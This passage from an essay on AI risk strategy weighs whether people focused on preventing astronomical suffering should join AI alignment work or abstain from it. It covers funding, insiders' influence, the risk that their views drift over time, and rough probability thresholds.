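Funding would give suffering-focused people much more to offer than abstention. Macroscopic Ventures puts its grants and investments in AI, other long-term risks and animal welfare at up to $100 million a year. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year, that would pay for 200 researchers. A donor with a tenth of this budget could offer to fund 20 researchers at an alignment group in exchange for some work on s-risks, whereas a promise by 20 people to abstain would delay AI by about an hour a year.

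### Whether insiders keep their influence and their views

A suffering-focused researcher at a large company may have very little influence. By one tally, only 3.4% of staff at four leading AI companies worked on safety in 2026, and those who worry about s-risks are a small part of that group. Commercial pressure may determine most of what she would like to change.

A researcher's influence can outweigh her effect on timing even if both are small. Suppose each year of delay would cut the probability of an s-risk by one percentage point, which is generous to the case for abstention. Five years of her alignment work bring AI forward by 17.5 minutes, which raises that probability by about 1 in 3 million. Joining the field is better if her influence over those five years lowers the probability by more than this. If each year of her work brings AI forward by 70 minutes instead, the threshold is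 1 in 150,000.

Her influence could also make things worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that some attempts to promote safe Pareto improvements might undermine them, and it studies how to recognise measures that would backfire. A well-meant change to an AI's values might also turn a complete failure into the kind of near miss Tomasik fears. The thresholds therefore apply to her expected influence minus the expected harm. They are low enough that a careful person can reasonably hope to pass them, but nobody has shown that people in these jobs usually do.

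She may also come to care less about suffering, or judge her employer too favorably. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruists are now too closely tied to AI companies to stop them, and that too many are willing to let AI take over the future. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes Anthropic as a $1 trillion public company that is losing some of the allies who helped make it. An employee with shares in such a company and friends who work there has obvious reasons to think well of it. People who have spent years on AI safety also have a reason to believe the work does more good than harm, wherever they do it.

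Joining is worth less if a researcher's views gradually change afterwards, but only a fast change would remove its value entirely. If she has a 15% chance each year of losing interest in s-risks, she can still expect to spend 3.7 of her first five years trying to reduce them. The loss is larger if she later uses her reputation to defend decisions she would once have opposed. The employees most critical of the company may also be the most likely to resign, though Hubinger is an exception, and their departures would leave a more contented staff.

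A researcher can guard against this by writing down before she starts what she hopes to change, and by asking people outside the company to check each year whether she has done anything her replacement wouldn't have. If she hasn't, leaving will barely change when AI arrives, but it will free her to do work that would otherwise go undone.
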